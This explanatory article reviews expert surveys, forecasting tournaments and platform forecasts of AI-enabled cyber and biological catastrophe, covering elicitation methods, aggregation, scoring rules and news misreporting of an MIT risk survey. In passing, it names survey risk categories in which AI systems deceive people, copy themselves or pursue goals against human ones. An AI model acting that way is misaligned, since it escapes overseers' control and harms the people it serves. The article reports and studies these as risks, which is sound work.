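# Expert and forecaster estimates of AI-enabled cyber and biological catastrophe

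## What is being estimated, and by whom

Since 2022, researchers have asked specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will help to cause a disaster. These estimates often cover cyber disasters, such as attacks on the computer systems behind electricity, hospitals or banking, and biological disasters, meaning epidemics that people start deliberately or by accident. Either kind counts as AI-enabled when people or AI systems cause the harm with material help from AI, although studies differ on how much help they require. A government or company with a limited budget for defence needs to know which kind is more likely, and by when.

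Published estimates differ widely, and much of the difference comes from the harm threshold, the number of deaths or the financial loss at which a study counts an event as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates at two thresholds from a single survey of one panel. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress stays slow and 5% if it is rapid.

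There is also more evidence for estimating cyber risks than biological ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on when AI developers should treat a capability as dangerous, describes cyber panels that can draw on decades of breach reports and catalogues of software flaws, and biological panels that must reason about attacks that have not occurred. But the cyber record consists mostly of ordinary intrusions, and it offers much less guidance on an attack with mass deaths.

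### Three meanings of a ranking

A claim that cyber risk ranks above or below biological risk may be based on the probability of passing a harm threshold, the expected severity, or the number of experts who name each risk as a top concern.

Expected severity weights the harm of each outcome by its probability, and it can rank risks in the opposite order from probability alone. Suppose a panel estimates a 10% chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people and a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million. If a catastrophe is defined as at least 1,000 deaths, the cyberattack is ten times as likely to be one. But the epidemic has 100,000 expected deaths, compared with 100 for the cyberattack. With a threshold of a million deaths, the epidemic is also the more likely catastrophe, because the cyberattack no longer counts.

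Many surveys score severity on a short scale instead of in deaths or dollars. If the top mark covers everything above a million deaths, an epidemic that kills 2 million people and one that kills 2 billion receive the same score, so the average score does not reflect the difference between them.

A count of how many experts name a risk as a top concern is not an estimate of its probability. Experts may name a risk because it is vivid, because it falls outside their own field, or because they think others neglect it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found that overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

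### The respondents

Most studies distinguish domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject, from people chosen for their forecasting skill. Domain experts include AI specialists, who know how the systems work and how fast they are improving, though few have grown a virus or defended a power company's network. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists know the practical obstacles to an attack but may know less about how AI is likely to develop.

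Knowledgeable or senior people do not necessarily give good probability estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, and that reframing a question can change the answers substantially. Surveys about AI risk may instead over-represent pessimists, as Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer may be more worried than their peers.

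Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Others qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Both records come largely from geopolitical questions. Whether the skill carries over to technical questions is less clear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists as unresolved whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much a language model would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

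Some studies also ask the public, which shows whether specialists see more danger than other people do. On the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, the Forecasting Research Institute reports 35% for the public, a little over half the expert figure.

### The exercises

All of these studies use elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. The rounds also reveal disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently.

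Forecasting tournaments reward participants for accuracy. The largest one on global catastrophes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, also rewarded persuasive argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion between superforecasters and specialists, neither group had materially changed the other's views. This suggests that more discussion alone would not resolve the disagreement over the estimates.

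Standing panels survey the same people repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with 339 experts and has monthly surveys. Because the membership stays largely the same, a change in the answers is more likely to mean that panelists changed their minds than that the sample changed. On public platforms such as Metaculus, by contrast, anyone may join and choose which questions to answer, so the group of forecasters may differ from one forecast to the next.

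In a conditional elicitation, respondents first estimate a baseline risk, then give a second probability assuming that something else is true, for instance that AI has reached a stated capability. The difference between the two estimates may reflect more than the effect of AI. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because they expect mandates mainly in places where many people are already dying. *Reciprocal Scoring* addresses this by having respondents imagine the change happening immediately, with everything else held equal. A question about AI and epidemics needs the same care, because a world in which AI reaches some biological capability early may also differ in other ways.

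A risk model breaks an attack into steps and quantities, which experts estimate separately. A quantity of particular interest is uplift, the improvement in an attacker's performance, or the rise in risk, from AI help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts investigate and discuss each quantity, then give a best guess and an interval. The researchers then aggregate the answers. Breaking the attack down makes the reasoning visible, but small errors multiply. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, works about 3% of the time. If the experts put every step at 60% instead, the estimate for the whole attack rises to nearly 8%.

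### From one year to several

Some studies ask about a single year and others about a period of five, 25 or 75 years. To compare them, let *p* be the probability of the event in one year. The year then passes without it with probability 1 − *p*. If the risk is the same every year, and each year is independent of the others, *n* years pass without the event with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability *P* of at least one event in the period is therefore:

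P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the two best-known annual figures on AI and biology. It puts the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Over five years, these annual risks compound to about 1.5% and 7.3% respectively. Comparing the one-year baseline directly with another source's five-year forecast therefore understates the baseline by a factor of almost five.

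The assumption that risk stays constant is doubtful here, because AI capabilities and safeguards change from year to year. Respondents to the study above were asked only about 2028, so they gave no estimate for 2032.

The assumption of independence can also fail, even if the risk stays constant. Suppose a forecaster gives 1.5% a year because she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be zero or 3%. Whichever figure is true applies in every year, so the years are not independent. Over 25 years the formula gives about 31%, but her beliefs imply about 27%. Over five years the two answers differ by less than half a percentage point, so the conversion is safer for short periods and small risks.

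### Combining a panel's answers

Researchers usually publish one number for a group, and the choice of average can affect that number more than any single respondent's answer. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is about 4.4%.

| Way of combining | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle answer | 0.5% |
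| Geometric mean | the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together | about 0.8% |
| Mean | the sum divided by five | about 4.4% |

If the most worried expert moves from 20% to 60%, the median does not change, the geometric mean rises to about 1%, and the mean rises to about 12%. Which is preferable depends on what one thinks of that expert. The median protects the result against careless or extreme answers, but it also discards a warning from the one person who may know something the others do not, and that warning may deserve weight in a decision about insurance or defence. The geometric mean lies between the median and the mean in this example, but a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, leaves zeros out of its typical aggregates, which raises them.

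The mean can be lower than the median. In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, about an accident that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion, had a median of 75.0% and a mean of 64.1% because the outliers were low. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas Murphy and colleagues report medians except where a respondent's answers across several scenarios must add up to 100%. A few respondents tend to give very high answers about rare catastrophes, so a mean from one study will usually be higher than a median from another even if the two panels hold identical views.

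Comparing medians can also misrepresent which risk most experts consider more likely. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of cyber and biological catastrophe, in that order, as 0.5% and 1%, 3% and 2%, and 4% and 5%. The median is 3% for cyber and 2% for biological catastrophe, yet two of the three experts think biological catastrophe is more likely. A study has to compare each expert's two estimates to learn how experts rank the risks.

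### Scoring forecasts

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 1% right or wrong, but researchers can test a forecaster's record over many questions. They use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The most common one, the Brier score, is in its simplest form the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *r* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* equals *q*, so exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the expected score.

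*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance across many questions, because a forecaster can do well on a few by luck. If the true chance on every question is 70%, a forecaster who always answers 70% beats one who always answers 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question on the Brier score, which measures squared error. It takes more than 300 independent questions before that lead exceeds twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. By the same test, distinguishing a correct 1% forecast from a mistaken 0.1% takes about 2,000 questions. Nobody has that many comparable questions about catastrophes, and they would take too long to resolve.

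The outcomes of questions about 2050 or 2100 come too late to reward or embarrass forecasters, and nobody can ever check what would have happened without a safeguard. Karger and colleagues therefore proposed reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters with good records are divided into independent groups and each tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and be well calibrated, the best way to predict them is to work out the most accurate answer. In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters under this rule were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

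The method depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Its inventors acknowledge that a whole group could settle on a lazy answer such as zero and all collect the prize, so they want participants with reputations to protect. The method also does not penalize a mistake that both groups share. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the experimental results very promising but leaves open whether they hold outside that set-up.

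The 2022 tournament used a related measure, asking participants to predict one another's forecasts as well as the events themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the fifth who did worst. The gap may mean that people who understand opposing arguments arrive at lower estimates of risk. It may also reflect people's frequent assumption that others think as they do, which in a group where most forecasts are low would by itself make low forecasters better at predicting the rest.

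Forecasts of what a panel will say are also easy to confuse with forecasts of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented forecasts of panellists' future opinions about AI progress as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised both the post and the report behind it.

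## Surveys in which experts rank many AI risks

Earlier surveys mostly estimated the danger from AI as a whole, and few compared one AI risk with another. To make such comparisons, Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists about 24 risks, using the same five-year period and scale of harm for each. They published the results of this Delphi study in June 2026. None of the 24 categories covered AI-enabled cyberattacks alone or biological weapons alone, so the study cannot show which of the two the panel thought more likely, although news reports have cited the results in stories about hacking and about engineered pathogens.

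### The panel and the questions

To qualify, participants needed two years' experience in a relevant role, such as research at an AI laboratory or work on AI policy, or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. The criteria did not require experience with pathogens or network defence. The researchers invited people directly, asked participants to nominate colleagues, recruited through professional networks and opened a public self-nomination form. They could track responses only from people they had invited directly or colleagues had nominated, and 163 of those 826 people completed the survey. Of the participants who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies developing the most advanced AI.

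Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. 84 people rated "weapons and cyberattacks" and 120 rated "dangerous capabilities". Across all 24 risks, the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The figure of 272, which most news reports quote, therefore overstates how many people contributed to any single estimate. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about the areas they work on.

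The first round took place in September 2025, and two rounds of revision followed in October and November. To save time, the researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged. For at least some questions, participants saw an AI-written summary above the other experts' comments. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

In the wording published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the main question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a named risk between 2025 and 2030. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, so an expert who gave 20 points to the top level was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues preferred this to asking for a single level, which would have hidden how unsure each expert was.

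The levels covered ten kinds of harm. These are the definitions for the three that matter most for cyber and biological attacks:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut, for example |
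| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power, or a national internet blackout |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental or global collapse, such as several countries without power |

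The other seven kinds of harm were property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, and harm to civil rights, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause more than one kind, experts had to use the highest level it reached in any of them. An attack that collapsed the power supply of several countries, or the rise of a total surveillance state, would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

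Every expert answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they thought a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. As a result, experts may have imagined quite different policies.

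### What the panel answered

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, the average level from 1 to 5 after weighting each level by the points it received. These were the top five:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
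| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to AI developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and the weapons and cyberattacks category is far too small to rank one above the other. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the actual respondents and recalculates the mean. They show how much the mean might change with a different set of similar experts, but they do not allow for the possibility that such experts, as a group, are too worried or not worried enough.

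Risks with the same mean level can have quite different chances of catastrophe, as the three tied at 3.49 do. An expert who splits the points equally between levels 3 and 4 has a mean of 3.5 and sees no chance of catastrophe, while one who splits them equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 has the same mean and sees a 25% chance. Averaging also counts the steps between levels as equal, although the step from "substantial" to "severe" goes from fewer than 100 casualties to as many as a million deaths. For someone concerned with mass-casualty attacks, the chance of catastrophe is the more useful column.

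Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Mitigations lowered every estimate, and only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The estimates for the first two fell by about ten and nine percentage points, among the largest reductions. Experts may have thought these two risks easier to reduce, or known of measures already under way, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started highest. The researchers say their design cannot separate these explanations.

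In a different question, all participants saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities drew 21.6%, although it had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe. The researchers did not ask for a full ranking because people who tested the survey found it artificial to rank risks beyond the first few.

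The experts also rated national security as extremely vulnerable both to weapons and cyberattacks and to dangerous capabilities. Across most risks, they saw AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the greatest responsibility for prevention. These ratings can help decide where to direct protection and regulation, but not how to divide a budget between cyber and biological defence, because they use the same combined categories.

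### One category for malware and biological weapons

Saeri and colleagues use "weapons and cyberattacks" as a short name for the category "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It covers the use of AI to write malware, to build lethal autonomous weapons, and to develop or improve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each expert gave one set of points for the whole category.

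The 21% average for the category does not show which of its parts the experts considered most likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose for simplicity that the category contained only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that no expert expected both to cause a catastrophe within five years. The panel's averages might then have been 20% for cyberattacks and 1% for biological weapons, or the reverse. However, experts who answer consistently cannot rate one part as more likely to cause a catastrophe than the whole category, so their average for either cyberattacks or biological weapons alone should be no higher than 21%. This limit applies only to catastrophes under the study's own broad definition.

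Comparing "weapons and cyberattacks" with "dangerous capabilities" does not help, because both categories cover cyber-offence and weapons development. Dangerous capabilities also covers deception, persuasion and the ability of AI systems to spread copies of themselves. The two categories are meant to differ in the cause of harm. Weapons and cyberattacks covers only harm from people using AI as a tool, whereas dangerous capabilities also includes harm from accidents and from AI systems that act against human goals. Saeri and colleagues concede that the two overlap in practice, and that AI help with making a biological weapon could reasonably belong in both. Some cyber risk falls outside both, since the study lists attacks on AI systems themselves, and fraud and scams, as separate risks.

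The comments that the researchers published give some idea of what respondents had in mind. Of the five on weapons and cyberattacks, four discuss only cyberattacks and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools in passing. Four of the five on dangerous capabilities mention biological threats or unconventional weapons in general. The other is about drones in Ukraine, although only the definition of weapons and cyberattacks names autonomous weapons. Respondents may therefore have treated weapons and cyberattacks as mainly about cyber risk and given more thought to biology under dangerous capabilities. Ten comments cannot establish this, particularly as the researchers chose them partly for clarity and variety.

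One participant separated cyber and biological risks in a written answer about the three most concerning risks, listing AI-enabled cyberweapons first and the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats second. The participant described the cyber threat as already under way and the biological one as something AI could make possible. The survey could not show how many others would have agreed.

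The comments also show that respondents understood "catastrophe" differently. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, and treated that as the catastrophic level. The figure appears to come from spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. On this reading, many ordinary intrusions can add up to a catastrophe, which is nearly certain because it is already happening. Someone who pictured a single devastating attack would give a much lower estimate. The question allowed both readings because it asked about harm from a risk over five years and did not specify one event. Biological weapons do not raise this problem, because there is no steady flow of AI-assisted biological attacks whose damage could be added up.

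The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change helps only if experts judge one year or one event at a time, because losses of $20 billion a year still reach the new threshold within the study's five years.

Saeri and colleagues took their list of risks from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database whose compilers sorted 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups meant to cover the whole field without overlapping. The list suits broad comparisons, such as weapons with discrimination or unemployment. But it groups weapons with cyberattacks, so the ratings don't separate the cyber and biological risks that someone choosing between defences against them needs to compare. Splitting the categories would have lengthened an already long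 survey, in which participants rated each of their risks under two scenarios and then judged seven kinds of organisation or person and 14 sectors of the economy.

### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. Their participants had no record of accurate forecasts, and the researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Worried people may also have been overrepresented among the volunteers. Both factors would tend to raise the estimates, but nobody can say by how much until some of the questions are resolved.

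The panel also disagreed most about catastrophes. Its members mostly placed the expected level of harm near the middle of the scale but differed sharply over how many points to give the top level. They disagreed less where past events could guide their estimates, as with cybercrime, and more about dangerous capabilities. A minority of very high answers could therefore account for much of the 21% mean.

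Comparisons with other forecasts offer only limited support for the survey's results. The researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a tenfold margin around 21% covers everything from about 2% to 100%. Tournament forecasts of AI catastrophes by 2030 were far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they concerned events that kill about 800 million people.

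Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found it easier to imagine a security disaster crossing a threshold on the harm scale than a slow social decline doing so, which would raise the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks relative to those for inequality. They also doubt that the catastrophic levels are equivalent across the ten kinds of harm. A permanent worldwide dictatorship is on the same level as a million deaths but might be closer in gravity to 100 million. The average for weapons and cyberattacks may also combine estimates based on different harms. An expert who thought mainly of malware could reach the top level through financial losses, while one who thought of an epidemic would be more likely to start from deaths.

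### How news reports used the figures

The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), included the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and that nobody should combine their probabilities into one figure. Many later reports omitted this warning or blurred the categories.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 on AI executives' fear that someone will use AI to create a deadly pathogen. It cited a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with mitigations. Both numbers match the study, but the article left "cyberattacks" out of the second category's name. A reader would reasonably take the second figure as an estimate for weapons such as the pathogen in the story, when it also covers malware. The word "another" could also lead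 readers to add the two figures to get 24%, although a single AI-assisted epidemic could count towards both. The article correctly places help with biological weapons under dangerous capabilities, but that category also includes deception and cyber-offence, and the study gives no separate figure for pathogens.

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* made the opposite change and divided the category. Its list of the most concerning risks puts AI-enabled cyberattacks first and AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons second. The panel did not rate the two separately, so this ranking does not come from the study.

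Other reports changed the meaning of the probabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned only later that $100 billion in losses or severe damage to society would also qualify. It then presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. That list includes false information, at 12.8%, but omits AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, to which the panel gave about 17%. The article also suggested that all five risks stay above 10% with mitigations, but competitive dynamics falls to 7% and false information also falls below 10%.

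NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* kept both deaths and dollar losses in its definition, but followed the panel's estimates with findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on how feasible AI-written laboratory protocols have become. Those findings concern what AI models can do in biology and chemistry, and do not show that the experts had biology in mind when they gave dangerous capabilities 21.5%.

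The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continued "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", which misreported an average probability as a share of respondents. If every expert had given a 20% chance, the average would be 20%, but all of them would have thought dangerous capabilities possible. The article's summary correctly described the figure as a chance.

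Some accounts followed the study more closely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* kept weapons and cyberattacks together and reported that the experts named different top concerns. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* correctly described the top five as the risks with the highest expected severity.

### Surveys that do not ask for probabilities

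Surveys that ask for verbal ratings rather than probabilities are quicker to answer, but their results are harder to compare. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These shares cannot be read as probabilities, because one researcher may call a 5% chance somewhat plausible while another reserves the phrase for a 40% chance.

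Business surveys often cover cyber risk alone. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consulting firm Accenture, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year, and 87% identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk during 2025. Respondents compared these vulnerabilities only with other cyber risks, so the result is not evidence about biological risks. A fast-growing risk may also be small or unable to cause a catastrophe.

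AI-related vulnerabilities can also be weaknesses in the AI tools a company has adopted, rather than attackers' use of AI. The share of respondents who check the security of such tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. Chief executives named cyber-enabled fraud as their top concern, while heads of information security worried more about ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, and about their suppliers. The mix of specialists on a panel could similarly affect how it ranks cyber risk against biological risk.

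## Forecasting tournaments and public forecasting platforms

Tournaments and forecasting platforms, unlike these surveys, reward accuracy with prizes, points or play money, so they need written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether an event has happened. These criteria make forecasts easier to check. They also change what people are forecasting, because an attack that doesn't meet them counts as a "no".

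### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022, so its forecasts about AI predate the release of ChatGPT that November. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons over four stages with the help of teammates. Each team summarised the strongest argument for its median forecast and plausible reasons for a higher or lower one. The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward participants for forecasts about dates after 2030.

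The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These are the median estimates for 2100, with AI specialists answering on AI and biological risk specialists on pathogens:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
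| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| A natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |
| A natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the superforecasters gave 0.73% and the AI specialists 5%.

The two groups came closest to agreeing on natural epidemics, where they had a historical record to work from. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Williams also wrote with the organisers, reports that teams most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. Most forecasters gave lower estimates, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. They had no comparable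 record for engineered pathogens. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both lethal and contagious, and about why a state or terrorist group would want a weapon it cannot aim.

The main tournament included no questions on catastrophe or extinction from engineered or natural pathogens because the organisers feared that written arguments about such events would give readers dangerous ideas. Participants instead gave these estimates, without reasons, in surveys before and after the tournament. The figures in the table come from the second survey, which only seven biological risk specialists completed, so the specialists' 3% and 1% are each the median of seven answers. Fourteen specialists had completed the first survey, eight of them graduate students. The organisers had recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that these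 experts do not represent the field.

Participants in the main tournament forecast whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among specialists. Superforecasters considered extinction from such a pathogen 400 times less likely than this, while specialists considered it ten times less likely. The groups therefore disagreed moderately about whether a very large engineered epidemic will happen, but far more about whether one could kill nearly everyone.

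The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They expected 3.4 attacks with biological weapons that each kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, compared with two for the superforecasters. Their median for attacks that kill at least 100,000 was zero, yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 800 million people by 2100. The later date explains part of the difference. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to specific ways a disaster could happen, or may have been thinking of one the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

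### Where biological risk ranked

Every group of participants thought biological risk the least likely of the tournament's three human-made risks to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The ranking of nuclear and AI risk depended on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI, but gave extinction from nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

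An epidemic that an AI system designed could count under both the engineered-pathogen questions and the AI questions, so this ranking does not show that AI-enabled biological attacks are unlikely compared with other harm from AI. The engineered-pathogen questions covered pathogens made with or without AI, and the AI questions did not exclude biology. When teams discussed how AI might cause a catastrophe, they mentioned biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains.

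No question covered cyber catastrophe. AI, nuclear weapons and biology were the only human-made risks, so forecasters could account for a cyberattack only as a way one of these might cause harm, or in the question about catastrophe from any cause. Superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe from any cause at 9.05% by 2100, while their estimates for nuclear weapons, AI, pathogens and other natural disasters add up to about 8%. The remaining percentage point is not an estimate of cyber risk, because medians from separate questions need not add up and any cause missing from the list could account for the difference.

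When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded.

The forecasters' probability estimates are less reliable than the order in which they rank the risks. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the tournament's lead author, said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low. He also noted that people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others. A generally gloomy or cheerful outlook would raise or lower all of a person's estimates but have less effect on their ranking of the risks.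 The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, all of them short-term.

### Samotsvety's ten-year estimates

In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, considered a much lower threshold over a shorter period. They estimated the chance that each of various causes would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten. Not everyone answered every question:

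| Cause | Individual answers | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35%, 40% | 9.7% |
| Unintentional biological or chemical event | 0.8%, 2%, 10% | 2.6% |
| Biological weapons | 2%, 2%, 2.5% | 2.2% |

Samotsvety's summary rounds the AI figure to 10%. It gives 2.4% for unintentional events, but the three individual answers combine to 2.6%. The group used the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). For AI, the ordinary mean would have been 17% and the median 13%.

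Only three people gave each of the biological figures. If the one who answered 10% for unintentional events had skipped the question, the combined estimate would have been 1.3%, half the published figure. The close agreement on biological weapons is also weak evidence that the estimate is precise, since three people from one small group may rely on the same sources. One comment based a figure of about 1.5% on the siege of Caffa in 1346, when the attackers used the bodies of plague victims as weapons and may have helped bring the Black Death to Europe. Williams cites historians who doubt that the siege had this effect. Another comment mentioned new kinds of attack that specialised AI could make possible. The 2.2% estimate therefore combines medieval history with expectations about technology, and there is no way to tell how much of it reflects AI.

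The AI and biological figures also overlap, because under Samotsvety's rules an event that fits several categories counts in each. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count as AI, biological weapons and war. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of AI far more capable than humans within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in that case, and a 20% chance otherwise. Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, which matches the highest answer. This forecaster's estimates include wars fought with AI. Another commenter doubted whether such wars belonged in the category, so some of the spread from 1% to 40% may come from different readings of the question.

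The list had no entry for cyberattacks. A cyberattack that killed a million people might have counted as AI, war, or "the unexpected", a catch-all category that received 21%.

### The RAND question on state cyberattacks

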